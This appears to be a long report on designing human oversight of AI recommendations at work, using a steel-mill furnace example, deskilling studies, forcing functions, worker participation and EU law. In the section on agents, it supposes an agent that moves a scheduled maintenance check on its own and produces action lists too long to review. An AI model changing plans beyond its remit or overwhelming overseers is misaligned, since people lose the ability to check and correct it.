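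Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 participants, who had to find the exit of a maze with a simulated AI. In easy mazes, explanations didn't change how much people followed the AI's wrong answers. In harder mazes, people who saw an explanation followed wrong answers less than those who saw only the AI's answer. Explanations that were easier to understand reduced this overreliance more. People also relied on wrong answers less when a correct answer earned them more money. In the last study, people put a higher monetary value on an explanation when it was easy to understand and the maze was hard.

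The role of money suggests that an employer can encourage or discourage checking without changing the explanation. If the operator at the mill counted a bad slab as 60 minutes of lost work instead of 20, blindly following the AI would lose 6 minutes on average, and even the chart would be worth reading. But an operator with only two minutes before the next slab could not read the chart, however much was at stake.

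Better software also makes checking less worthwhile. If it were wrong about only one slab in fifty, following without checking would lose 0.4 minutes on average, less than the half-minute needed to look at the slabs. A sensible operator would stop looking, and would miss the occasional error that the explanation could have revealed. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) distinguishes between judging reliance by its outcome and judging it by the strategy behind it. The operator who stops looking has a reasonable strategy but will sometimes get a bad outcome, and the person who investigates the cold steel may judge the operator by the outcome alone.

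### Checking a reason and checking the answer

Fok claims that explanations are useful only to the extent that they let a person verify the AI's answer, which is a stronger claim than Vasconcelos and colleagues make. Fok adds that most tasks do not allow easy verification, whatever the explanation method.

A person can check the AI's solution to a maze by tracing the route from the start to the exit. Similarly, a worker who looks at the highlighted corner of a circuit board can often see that a part is missing. Explanations of a car's price don't allow this kind of check. A person who learns that low mileage raised the AI's estimate knows something more about the AI, but not whether the car is worth $15,000.

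The furnace falls in between. If the screen gives thin slabs as the reason, the operator can check whether the slabs are thin, but not whether thin slabs call for 12 degrees rather than 8. This check would reveal that the software had the wrong thickness, but not that it had learned the wrong response to thin slabs. Fok's claim therefore seems slightly too strong for work like this, where verifying part of the answer could prevent some bad slabs. But an operator who confirms that the slabs are thin may become too sure of the whole recommendation.

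Workers with more time can check explanations more thoroughly. Senoner and Feuerriegel describe engineers at a semiconductor factory who used explainable AI to look for the causes of quality problems. The engineers compared its explanations with what they knew about the process, then designed experiments to confirm the suspected causes. An operator with two minutes per slab has no time for such experiments. Quality losses at the factory fell by more than 50%, but the article does not compare these engineers with others who had only conventional tools, so the AI's share of the improvement is unclear.

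Explanations also have uses other than verification. A banker may need a reason to give a customer, and a new operator may learn from repeated explanations when thin slabs need a cooler zone. Fok's claim is about individual decisions, so explanations that never help the operator verify a recommendation could still teach the operator something over a year.

### Control or only the feeling of it

An explanation adds control when it leads the worker to act differently if the recommendation is wrong. The mill could test this in a furnace simulator by giving operators some recommendations with a correct reason and others with a false one, such as thin slabs when the slabs are thick. The value of the explanation would be the share of false reasons after which operators refuse, minus the share of correct reasons after which they refuse. These are invented results for two displays:

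| Display | Refusals after a false reason | Refusals after a correct reason | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The next slabs are 20 mm thinner" | 60% | 10% | 50 points |
| "Based on patterns in 40 similar furnaces" | 5% | 5% | 0 points |

With the second display, operators might well feel better informed and accept more recommendations, but they would do so equally whether the reason was true or false. In a satisfaction survey, operators could rate the explanations on both displays highly. The test would still not show whether operators can catch a wrong recommendation when the stated reason is true, such as a wrong response to slabs that really are thin.

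Even the first display gives operators more control only if the other conditions of effective authority hold. An operator who sees that the slabs are thick may still not have time to enter another setting.

Designers may have reasons to settle for giving workers a feeling of control. Pagliari and colleagues point out that explanations in recommendation systems can make the recommended items more persuasive and increase users' trust and satisfaction, and that explanation is sometimes hard to distinguish from manipulation. They argue that an explanation should help operators understand what an algorithm is meant to do and how, rather than get them to accept its proposals without discussion. An article published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute suggests that illusions of control may be useful when little is at stake, for example in training. They might be acceptable in a simulator if trainees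 later learn which of their inputs had an effect.

On the real furnace, an explanation that only reassures the operator could leave them worse off after a failure. If the shift log shows that the screen displayed a reason and the operator accepted it, a manager may conclude that the operator made an informed decision. The operator would then find it harder to argue that nobody could have known the recommendation was wrong, even if the reason was impossible to check in two minutes.

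## Interfaces that keep the worker judging

When a screen always supplies the figure, furnace operators lose the practice they need to spot a bad recommendation. Some designers have therefore changed when the recommendation appears, or replaced it with something else, so that workers keep forming their own judgments.

### Why judgment needs practice

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that engineers automate a process partly because they consider people unreliable, then leave a person to watch the automation and take over when it fails. Taking over requires more skill than routine work because something has already gone wrong, but skills fade when people do not use them. Bainbridge added that the first operators of an automated plant rely on what they learned running it by hand, experience that later operators lack.

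The most discussed evidence that experienced workers lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four centres in Poland introduced AI software that helps doctors detect them. Doctors then used it for some examinations and not for others, depending on the date. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared the examinations without AI in the three months before the change with those in the three months after it. The 19 doctors had an average of 28 years' experience. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reports these results:

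| Examinations without AI | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Number of examinations | 795 | 648 |
| Share that found an adenoma or cancer | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Adenomas found per examination | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Advanced adenomas found per examination | 0.062 | 0.063 |

The share of examinations that found at least one adenoma fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall in adenomas per examination was not statistically significant. Doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, about as often as before, but these were too rare for a firm conclusion.

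This kind of comparison cannot establish that AI caused the fall. Zhou notes that the patients differed somewhat between the two periods and that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), the AI researcher Venet Osmani notes that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. Osmani also doubts that someone with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that the doctors may only have changed their habits. Doctors who expect software to point things out may look around less. Zhou cites a study in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance when they had such software.

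A Norwegian trial found no loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. These are the shares of examinations in which they found a polyp at least 5 mm across:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
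|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 more experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, and neither group did significantly worse afterwards than before. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when their unaided results fell, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that this could explain why the two studies' results differ. The decline may therefore disappear once doctors stop using AI, which would fit a change of habit better than a loss of skill.

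The Norwegian trial could also have missed a real loss of skill. The less experienced doctors did their final examinations an average of about 17 months after their first, so ordinary learning may have offset any decline. The more experienced doctors gained nothing from the AI, so they may never have come to depend on it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study.

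The evidence that AI can stop people from acquiring a skill is better, because researchers can randomly assign learners to work with or without it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a software library they had never used. Half had an AI assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Those who had used AI averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to PPC Land's *AI coding tools could be stealing tomorrow's expertise while boosting today's productivity*. The AI did not make people significantly faster.

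The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, which is a skill people need in order to supervise an AI that writes it. Programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them. Scores also varied with how people used the assistant:

| How people used the AI | People | Average time | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got code from it, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
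| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Let it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then let it write the rest | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so those keener to learn may have chosen the better ones. But *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) found something similar among 124 people who solved logic puzzles before, during and after a period when some of them could buy hints from a simulated AI. People improved more if they spent a larger share of their time working alone before asking for a hint. The number of hints they bought made no clear difference once the analysis accounted for this.

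An employer could easily miss such effects. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that the data now collected on AI use mostly show how people apply the skills they have, not whether they are forming new ones. The mill's records would show that the slabs were heated well, but not whether the operators could have heated them without the software.

### Deciding first and other forced pauses

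If people build skill by working alone before getting help, the simplest remedy is to delay the help. Doctors and pilots use checklists and "time-outs" to interrupt quick, habitual thinking. Researchers call such techniques cognitive forcing functions and have adapted them to AI, hoping to reduce overreliance.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them with 199 people online. Participants looked at a photograph of a meal, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute for it. A simulated AI recognised the ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation straight away, while others saw them in one of these ways:

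| Design | What the person saw, in order |
|---|---|
| Deciding first | The photograph, then the AI's suggestion after giving an answer, with a chance to change it |
| Waiting | The photograph, then a message for 30 seconds that the AI was processing it, then the suggestion |
| On request | The photograph and a button, then the suggestion if they pressed the button |

The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the results below combine them:

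| | No AI | Suggestion straight away | Forced pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, people were more than three times as likely to get the ingredient right if they were forced to pause. They still did much worse on those meals than people who had no AI.

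Forced pauses did not improve accuracy over all the meals. Because the AI was wrong on a quarter of them, the averages imply that when it was right, people with a forced pause chose correctly about 67% of the time, compared with 72% for people who saw its suggestion straight away. The difference could be chance, but if it is real, forced pauses improve overall accuracy only where the AI is wrong fairly often. If the mill's software were wrong about 100 slabs in 1,000 and pauses had the same effects there, operators would judge 19 more of those 100 correctly, but 45 fewer of the other 900. The mill might still want the pauses if following a wrong recommendation cost much more than rejecting a right one, or if pauses kept operators in practice, which Buçinca and colleagues did not measure.

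People found the designs with forced pauses more complex to use, but on average they did not like or trust them significantly less. However, the more people liked or trusted a design, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong. If a mill lets its operators vote on a new screen, they could therefore choose the one that makes them worst at catching the AI's errors.

Buçinca and colleagues also report that the designs mainly benefited people who enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, a forced pause raised these people's rate of fully correct answers from 2% to 11%. The rate for everyone else rose from 3% to 6%, which was not a significant change. The gains were much closer in the first half of the task, choosing the right ingredient, where the share who succeeded rose from 8% to 29% among people who enjoy effortful thinking and from 9% to 26% among everyone else.

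Forced pauses do not always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants on the risk that psychiatric patients will become violent. Three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. This may be because a pause gives people time to think but no new information. Someone who looks at a meal for 30 seconds may notice the bread, but a patient's risk of violence is not visible in the same way.

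### Feedback on one's own habits

A less intrusive approach is to leave the AI as it is and tell people how they are using it. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, had 704 people practise fractions, most of them with an AI assistant that offered general guidance and gave the full answer only on request. Between exercises, some participants saw a message about how much help they had asked for and what this meant for their skills. The message roughly halved their odds of requesting a full answer and raised their odds of success on a later test without AI by about 50%.

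Maier and colleagues also tried giving people more points for doing the work themselves. A correct answer earned 10 points if they had used no AI or only general guidance, and 1 point if they had asked for the full answer. The researchers found no evidence that this changed how people used the AI or how well they did on the test.

Feedback has an advantage over an AI that refuses to give answers. According to research that Maier and colleagues cite, such refusals can discourage weaker learners, and people may switch to another AI if one is available. But the participants were there to practise fractions, so a reminder about learning suited their purpose. An operator with a slab due in two minutes may care more about the slab than about learning.

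### Evidence in place of an answer

In 2023, the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed a more thorough change called "evaluative AI". The worker proposes a hypothesis, such as "zone 3 is too hot", and the system lists the evidence for and against it without making a recommendation. The worker can then try another hypothesis and compare the two. Miller objects that recommendations make people assess the machine's idea when they should be developing their own.

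Le, Miller and colleagues tested a version of this in 2024. People made more accurate decisions when given evidence than when given recommendations. They also relied on the AI less, although this included using it slightly less when it was right. The design depends on the worker thinking of the right hypothesis. An operator who never suspects the zone 3 sensor will not ask about it. If the evidence comes from that same sensor, it could support the wrong conclusion.

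Aviation researchers have tried support that needs no hypothesis. When a flight cannot land at its destination, a conventional system recommends another airport, and the pilots have to work backwards from the recommendation to the reasons for it. In *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), Zhang and colleagues compared this with a system that supported professional pilots continuously, so they could reason forward from the situation to a decision. Pilots with continuous support thought more about matters outside the system's limits, and they decided faster when they also had recommendations. Wu and colleagues mention a chess study with a similar distinction, in which the effect of AI help depended on whether it prescribed moves or directed players' attention.

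At the furnace, forward support might highlight that the next slabs are thinner than the last ones, or that zone 3 reads much hotter than its neighbours, and leave the operator to decide what to do. The software would still influence the decision, because its designers choose what to highlight.

### Questions and adjustable answers

Software can also phrase its information as a question. "Could the zone 3 sensor be reading high?" gives the operator something to check, whereas an operator can accept "lower zone 3 by 12 °C" without looking at the furnace. Maier and colleagues describe an experiment on creative work in which an AI asked people questions to draw out their own ideas. The quality of the ideas did not decline and people still felt that the ideas were theirs, but they found that the work took more effort.

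In the earlier email experiment, by contrast, people felt less agency when they answered an AI's questions. Those questions determined what the reply would cover, whereas the questions in the creative task helped people develop ideas. A furnace screen that asked ten fixed questions and then calculated a setting would be closer to the email task, and might reduce the operator to supplying data.

Another option is to keep the recommendation and let the worker change it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018) that people were much more willing to use an imperfect forecasting model if they could adjust its forecasts. The size of the permitted adjustment hardly mattered. This helps an employer whose model forecasts better than its staff, because people who accept the model will make better forecasts.

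A small adjustment is less reassuring as a way to preserve a worker's judgment. If it makes people as willing to use a model as a large one does, they may be responding more to the feeling of control than to control itself. Suppose the furnace screen lets operators change each recommendation by up to 2 degrees. With the broken sensor, zone 3 is already slightly too cold, but the operator can only choose to lower it by somewhere between 10 and 14 degrees. The adjustment makes the software easier to accept but doesn't let the operator correct its mistake.

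*Negotiating the Shared Agency between Humans & AI in the Recommender System* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes letting news site readers set how much of what they see comes from AI recommendations. In the planned test, every participant gets the same 12 headlines, whatever they choose. This keeps the content from affecting the results, but it means that the test can measure only how much control people think they have.

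### Guidance in a control room

Control room operators face many alarms at once, so a design that works with one photograph at a time may fail for them. In *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024), 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, dealt with faults in a simulated formaldehyde plant. One group had paper instructions and an unranked list of alarms. A second had the same instructions, but with alarms ranked by importance. A third had the instructions on screen, and a fourth had on-screen instructions and suggestions from an AI.

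Ranking the alarms helped a great deal. People without the ranking resorted to trial and error, and some began with the wrong instructions because they could not tell which alarm was critical. Reactions to the AI's suggestions were more mixed. Several people did not notice them at first, and some skipped crucial steps while following them. Many preferred the on-screen instructions and used the AI only when they had no time to work through the instructions. People who tried to follow both stopped using the AI when the two seemed to conflict.

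Amazu and colleagues report these as observations, without counting how often each happened. They also describe a simpler design fault. The buttons for closing a window and for shutting down the plant in an emergency were both blue, and one participant pressed the wrong one.

*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) examined 47 people who worked with or without an AI system that, much like the furnace screen, gave specific values to set. The AI improved performance and reduced workload. Its effect on people's understanding of the plant is less clear, because the abstract reports greater awareness of the situation, while the introduction warns of over-reliance and a potential loss of awareness.

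These results are a reason not to just add an AI's advice to everything already on the screen. In an emergency, operators would have to reconcile that advice with the guidance they already have. The results also suggest that operators may turn to the AI mainly when they are short of time, which is when they are least able to check it.

### Redesigning the furnace screen

The mill could combine several of these designs. *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (Mansi, Kim and Riedl, 2026) offers a useful test of what to put on the screen. The researchers asked nine doctors and five teachers what they would do with different information from an AI, and linked 12 kinds of information to 60 actions. Some actions took place within the system, such as opening a patient's record, some took place outside it, such as calling a pharmacist, and others were only changes of mind. One doctor who wanted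 to see which variables a model used could think of nothing to do with them except trust the system more. By this test, a sensor reading that might prompt a call to maintenance deserves a place on the furnace screen more than a figure that only reassures the worker.

The mill could change the original screen in six steps:

| Change | What the operator sees | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Start with the situation | "Zone 3 reads 15 °C above its usual level. Fuel flow normal." | Speed on routine slabs |
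| 2. Ask for a direction | Three buttons: lower, leave, raise | About 15 seconds, and practice in choosing the exact figure |
| 3. Then show the recommendation with its main reason | "Lower by 12 °C. Main reason: zone 3 sensor." | Some independence, since the operator may defer to the software after all |
| 4. Show evidence if the two disagree | Readings for and against the operator's choice | More to read when time is short |
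| 5. Accept any setting | A dial with no limit around the recommendation, within the furnace's safety limits | Protection against bad adjustments |
| 6. Report back each month | "You changed your answer on 40 of 50 disagreements. The software was right on 30 of the 50." | Privacy, if managers can see it too |

With the broken sensor, the operator would first see that zone 3 reads high although its fuel flow has not changed. If the slab looked too dark, the operator might press "leave". The recommendation to lower the temperature would then contradict that choice, and the evidence would show that only one sensor supports the recommendation. The original screen gave the operator no reason to check the temperatures and fuel flows before accepting.

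Operators would be asked for a direction instead of a figure only because slabs are two minutes apart. They would need to practise choosing the size of a change elsewhere, perhaps in a simulator. Even giving a direction would take 25 minutes of a shift, at 15 seconds for each of 100 recommendations. Asking for one on only one recommendation in five would reduce this to 5 minutes.

Which recommendations to include depends on the purpose. To keep operators in practice, the mill should include ordinary slabs as well as difficult ones, so that operators remember what normal looks like. To catch errors, it should concentrate on cases where the software is likely to be wrong, such as unusually thin slabs or slabs processed in the first days after an update. A mixture would do some of both, but most routine recommendations would still get no more scrutiny than they do now.

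In the monthly report, the mill could score only the disagreements that engineers had investigated, because it often cannot tell whether a different setting would have done better. The report could also mislead operators. An operator who reads that the software was right in 30 of 50 cases may defer more often, even in the kinds of cases where the operator was right.

No experiment has tested these changes together. Most of the evidence for each one comes from people who spent less than an hour on an unfamiliar task, so the mill would have to test the new screen in a simulator, with planted errors, before relying on it.

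### When an agent does the whole job

An AI agent could take over much more than the setting of zone 3. Suppose the mill tells an agent to complete the night's orders with as little gas as possible. The agent rearranges the sequence of slabs, sets every zone and moves a maintenance check to the morning. The operator approves the plan beforehand or looks at the results afterwards, and no longer chooses any single setting.

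Small error rates matter more in such a workflow. If a plan has 20 steps and the agent gets each one right 98% of the time, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, assuming errors are independent and the agent does not correct them. In the other third of plans, the operator would have to find the one or two bad steps among many good ones.

Showing every step does not solve this. In *Less Interaction But More Explanation*, Jang and Sundar (2026) observe that ChatGPT's agent mode lists its actions as it goes, but lists too many for users to review, which may make people less inclined to check at all. They also warn that people may trust a result more because several agents worked on it, even if those agents share the same assumptions. If one agent plans the furnace settings and another approves them, both could be using the broken sensor.

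Jang and Sundar recommend that agents explain their plan before carrying it out and ask more questions at the start, particularly when a mistake would be costly. The mill's agent could usefully ask, "May the maintenance check wait until morning?", because the operator may know why someone scheduled the check for tonight. This recommendation comes from a position paper and is not based on an experiment. There is, however, some evidence for letting people edit a plan. *AI Watchdog* cites research on data analysis in which people became better at checking and steering an AI's work when it broke the task into goals and assumptions that they could change.

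Forced pauses could also work with plans. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) applies them to the plans an AI makes for a piece of writing. At the mill, a pause would make most sense before steps that are hard to undo, such as putting a slab into the furnace. Deciding first is harder to apply to plans, because an operator who had to write a full plan before seeing the agent's would save no work. The operator could instead name the two or three slabs most likely to cause trouble, then check how the plan handles them.

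Adjustable outputs would be valuable because workers could change one bad step without rejecting the whole plan. Jang and Sundar criticise ChatGPT's agent mode because users can intervene only by pausing the agent or by taking over its browser and doing the work themselves. They also suggest letting users choose which explanations they see and when. They cite a study in which people felt more in control when they could set the tone and length of an AI's answers, but choosing the tone would not help an operator who wants to keep tonight's maintenance check.

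Few of these designs help if the operator sees only the finished result. Feedback and evidence for and against a hypothesis about what went wrong are still useful, but by then the gas is burnt and the slabs are rolled, so the operator can only prevent the same mistake the next night.

Agents may also give workers less practice. Shen and Tamkin suspect that programmers would learn even less from an agent than from the chat assistant in their experiment, because they would not have to work out what to ask. An operator who approves plans all year might never set a zone. The mill could have operators plan and run an occasional shift themselves. This would use more gas, but the mill would still have people who can tell whether an agent's plan makes sense.

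## Work rules, worker participation and law

The mill could adopt every improvement to the furnace screen and still leave the operator with little authority, because software designers do not control staffing, discipline or pay. A manager can reprimand the operator for choosing a setting that the dial allows, and the mill can schedule slabs so close together that nobody has time to read the on-screen evidence against a recommendation.

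For *Decentering Technology in the Datafied Workplace*, Dencik, Brand and Metcalfe (2026) interviewed 34 call-centre workers in the United Kingdom and Greece about the technology their employers use to manage them. The workers had many complaints about the technology but mostly attributed them to company culture, the business model and their relationships with managers. The researchers found some of the British interviewees through union contacts, which may have made criticism of management more common.

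In *Governing algorithms, empowering people*, Patnaik, Gnankob and Nanda (2026) surveyed 290 employees in India whose organisations use AI in personnel management. Those who reported more human oversight of the AI also reported less stress from technology, and those who felt safe raising concerns reported more autonomy. The survey cannot establish causes, because employees who already had autonomy may have rated their employer's oversight more favourably.

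### Time, penalties and reasons

Operators who are expected to check recommendations need time to do it. *Process industry disrupted* (Vegter, Blok and Wesselink, 2025) studied a chemical plant where researchers were developing a data-analysis tool and a pharmaceutical plant that had recently introduced one. At the pharmaceutical plant, the tool once emailed a senior operator about a change in a tank's acidity before the regular monitor showed it, and the operator quickly fixed the problem. But using the tool properly meant watching a second screen, which the operator could not do for eight hours on top of the usual work. The operator logged in less and less, and colleagues stopped logging in altogether.

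At the mill, spending three minutes checking each of 100 recommendations would take five hours of an eight-hour shift. The mill could add a second operator, or let the operator hold a slab whenever something looks wrong. A right to hold work for a check is only a proposal, and it would have to account for the effect on the rest of the line.

Operators also need to know that a reasonable refusal will not count against them. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes research by Human Rights Watch in a dozen countries. Drivers for ride-hailing and delivery apps could refuse any ride, but they said they accepted unsafe ones because refusing could lower their ratings and put their accounts at risk.

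A rule against penalizing operators for refusing recommendations should judge each refusal by what the operator knew at the time. If the operator kept zone 3 hot because the slab looked too dark, the refusal was reasonable even if the steel later came out badly. The mill could still discipline an operator who refused recommendations without looking at the slabs. The customer service agents in India felt more autonomy when they could ignore the software's prompts, which offers some support for such a rule.

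The mill could also ask for a reason when the operator accepts a recommendation, and make accepting and rejecting equally easy. The operator would tap one of a few options, such as "slabs checked", "readings agree" or "no time to check". At five seconds each, 100 reasons would take about eight minutes of a shift. "No time to check" might be the most useful option, because the mill would learn how often operators accept recommendations without reviewing them. Operators would choose it only if managers did not punish them for it.

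This is also a proposal, and operators might soon tap the first option out of habit. The closest legal precedent is a Dutch case about the ride-hailing company Ola. According to *Data Laws at Work* (2025), an essay in the Yale Law Journal, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that a company must record how far and at what stage a human intervened in an automated decision. A log that contains reasons only for refusals would lack that information.

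### Someone who can change the system

An operator who discovers that the software gives poor recommendations for thin slabs can reject each one, but the software will keep making them. The operator needs a named person who can correct the model or switch off its recommendations for thin slabs. A supplier's helpline is not enough if the person who answers can only explain the output.

At the pharmaceutical plant, the head of data analysis told Vegter and colleagues that models often work well in theory while the user hears "this process needs your attention but I can't tell you why". She wanted operators to be able to disagree with a model and send feedback to its developers. Some workers have negotiated a right to know who is responsible for an algorithm. *Take the Mic* (2025), a report by the American advocacy organisation TechEquity, describes an agreement between Spanish unions and a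 food delivery platform that requires the platform to identify who developed the algorithm and who put it into use, and to give details of its training data and any impact assessments. This tells workers where to take a complaint, though it does not guarantee that the person named will act.

Someone also has to look at patterns across many recommendations. In 2020, a court in Bologna ruled that the delivery company Deliveroo had unlawfully penalised riders, because its system reduced their access to shifts if they had missed work, even when they were ill or on strike. A rider could hardly have discovered this rule from one lost shift.

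The mill could use its refusals in a similar way. Suppose operators refuse 30 recommendations in a month and 24 of them concern thin slabs, although only a tenth of all slabs are thin. A single refusal might be a hunch, but this pattern gives engineers a good reason to test the model on thin slabs. The redesign of Alibaba's packing software is the best evidence that this can work. It used packers' deviations to improve the instructions, which made packing faster, but it gave packers no say over the instructions.

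### A say before the system arrives

A company can easily leave operators out, as happened at the chemical plant that Vegter and colleagues studied. A researcher had built a model of the plant and wanted people in different jobs, including operators, to help interpret it. A plant manager, a production manager and a senior technologist came to the online meeting, but no operators did. Staff explained that operators had little access to video calls.

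Those present debated what the tool was for and who should use it. One manager said that earlier data projects had at best suggested small changes that anyone familiar with the process could have thought of, such as adjusting a temperature by a few degrees. The group decided that the technologist should use the tool for now, because it was too unfinished to give operators concrete suggestions. The plant manager added that operators have a healthy dislike of technology that is not transparent, and that their job requires them to be cautious rather than to experiment.

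This may have been a sensible decision, since an unreliable tool could have burdened the operators. But the group also decided part of the operators' future job without involving them. The pharmaceutical plant had changed its approach after earlier difficulties. Its developers used to show operators a finished model and ask what they thought of it, but now they first asked which production problems were hard to identify and whether a model could help.

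Vegter and colleagues recommend that operators take part in developing the system, give feedback while a company introduces it, and be able to adapt it to the way they work. They based these recommendations on interviews and observation at two plants, much of it done by video during the pandemic. Four of the six companies they approached declined to take part. The study did not test whether participation improves the product or increases operators' authority.

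Unions have negotiated stronger forms of participation. At the Central Ohio Transit Authority, management needs the union's consent before it introduces any autonomous vehicle technology, according to TechEquity. Kaiser Permanente, an American health care provider, has a partnership that involves workers in technology decisions at every level of the organisation, trains them and protects their economic security. TechEquity credits this combination with good results for workers and the organisation, but does not establish how much participation contributed.

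Workers can veto a system that requires their consent, but consultation only obliges management to hear them. TechEquity warns of "participation washing", in which an employer uses token consultation to endorse a harmful system. Inviting one operator at the mill to a demonstration the week before launch would be an example. To have a real say, operators would need paid time, enough training to question the supplier, and protection if they criticised the project. They would also need to be involved before management decided whether the software should improve the steel or save gas.

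### When one refusal affects everyone

Employers have a serious argument for expecting workers to follow a system consistently. A worker who sees only one part of the process can make a choice that seems right there but makes the overall result worse. Slabs arrive at the furnace two minutes apart, so an operator who holds one for four minutes may save it but leave the next two in the heat too long. The rolling stands may also depend on the planned temperature.

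An engineer at the chemical plant went further, saying that control-panel operators should not change anything unless something stops or looks abnormal. The engineers also said that only four or five operators on a shift of 30 really understood the process, while the rest reasoned from experience. Vegter and colleagues suggest that the first engineer was partly protecting their own area of responsibility. Still, if most operators would choose worse settings than the software, it would be hard to defend letting all of them override it freely.

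But consistency also spreads the software's mistakes. If the zone 3 sensor reads too high, operators who follow every recommendation will cool every slab, and the rolling stands will receive cold steel for the whole shift. A plant with interdependent tasks therefore has as much reason to let people raise the alarm as to restrict unannounced changes. The mill could let operators make small changes alone, require a call to the rolling stands before larger ones, and let anyone stop the line if they suspect a fault.

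Marx, Maia Avelino and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Have the Knowledge We Need?*, propose a framework for dividing decisions between people and AI in manufacturing. It separates an action into a trigger, a decision and its execution, with optional checks after the last two. An "orchestrator", which can be a person or an AI, then gives the main responsibility to the user, to the system or to both. The choice depends on what the company knows about the problem, and on four features of it:

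- whether the problem is routine
- how severe the consequences of a mistake are
- whether the goal is clear and measurable
- how many solutions are possible

One of their two examples is checking the paint on car parts. The company has thousands of past cases, each part either passes or fails, and mistakes are tolerable, so the AI can do the whole job. A person checks the AI's decisions when a new kind of part arrives. The other example, at the opposite extreme, is choosing the site of a new factory. There are many possible solutions and mistakes are costly, so people and AI share the work. Marx and colleagues note that in plants where one error can spread, companies generally use standard procedures and extra controls for high-stakes actions.

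The framework suggests that the mill's software should make most decisions about ordinary slabs and that the operator should be involved when slabs are unusually thin. This would at least settle in advance who decides what. At present, the operator is formally responsible for every decision but makes few of them. Marx and colleagues also suggest that systems should occasionally return automatable tasks to people so that they keep their skills.

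Marx and colleagues want a system to detect when it lacks relevant knowledge and request human help, but the software would classify a slab with a false temperature reading from the broken sensor as routine. The framework therefore needs a way for the operator to mark a case as non-routine. The framework comes from a position paper, and the two examples illustrate it but do not test it.

### What the AI Act requires of overseers

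The EU's AI Act turns some of these ideas into legal duties. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively and limit risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee such a system must be able to:

- understand its capacities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice anomalies
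- remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely

Article 14 mainly concerns the oversight that the system makes possible. Article 26 also requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The law firm DLA Piper points out that this wording draws attention to conditions in that organisation as well as to the developer's design.

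The AI Act does not specify how much authority an overseer needs. It sets no minimum time for a review, and Articles 14 and 26 do not expressly protect overseers from punishment by their employer for an override. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, argues that both laws neglect the quality of human oversight and how overseers fit into an organisation's governance.

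Employers must also inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. *Data Laws at Work* notes that this duty does not include explaining the rules the system uses to evaluate or pay people.

None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as managing workers and judging whether people can repay a loan. The duties will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

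### When a score counts as the decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions necessary for a contract, but people can then still demand human intervention and contest the result.

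A company might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring agency. A woman who had been refused a loan wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to make a contract. Otherwise the applicant would be left without information about the score, because the lender would not have it and the agency would not have to provide it.

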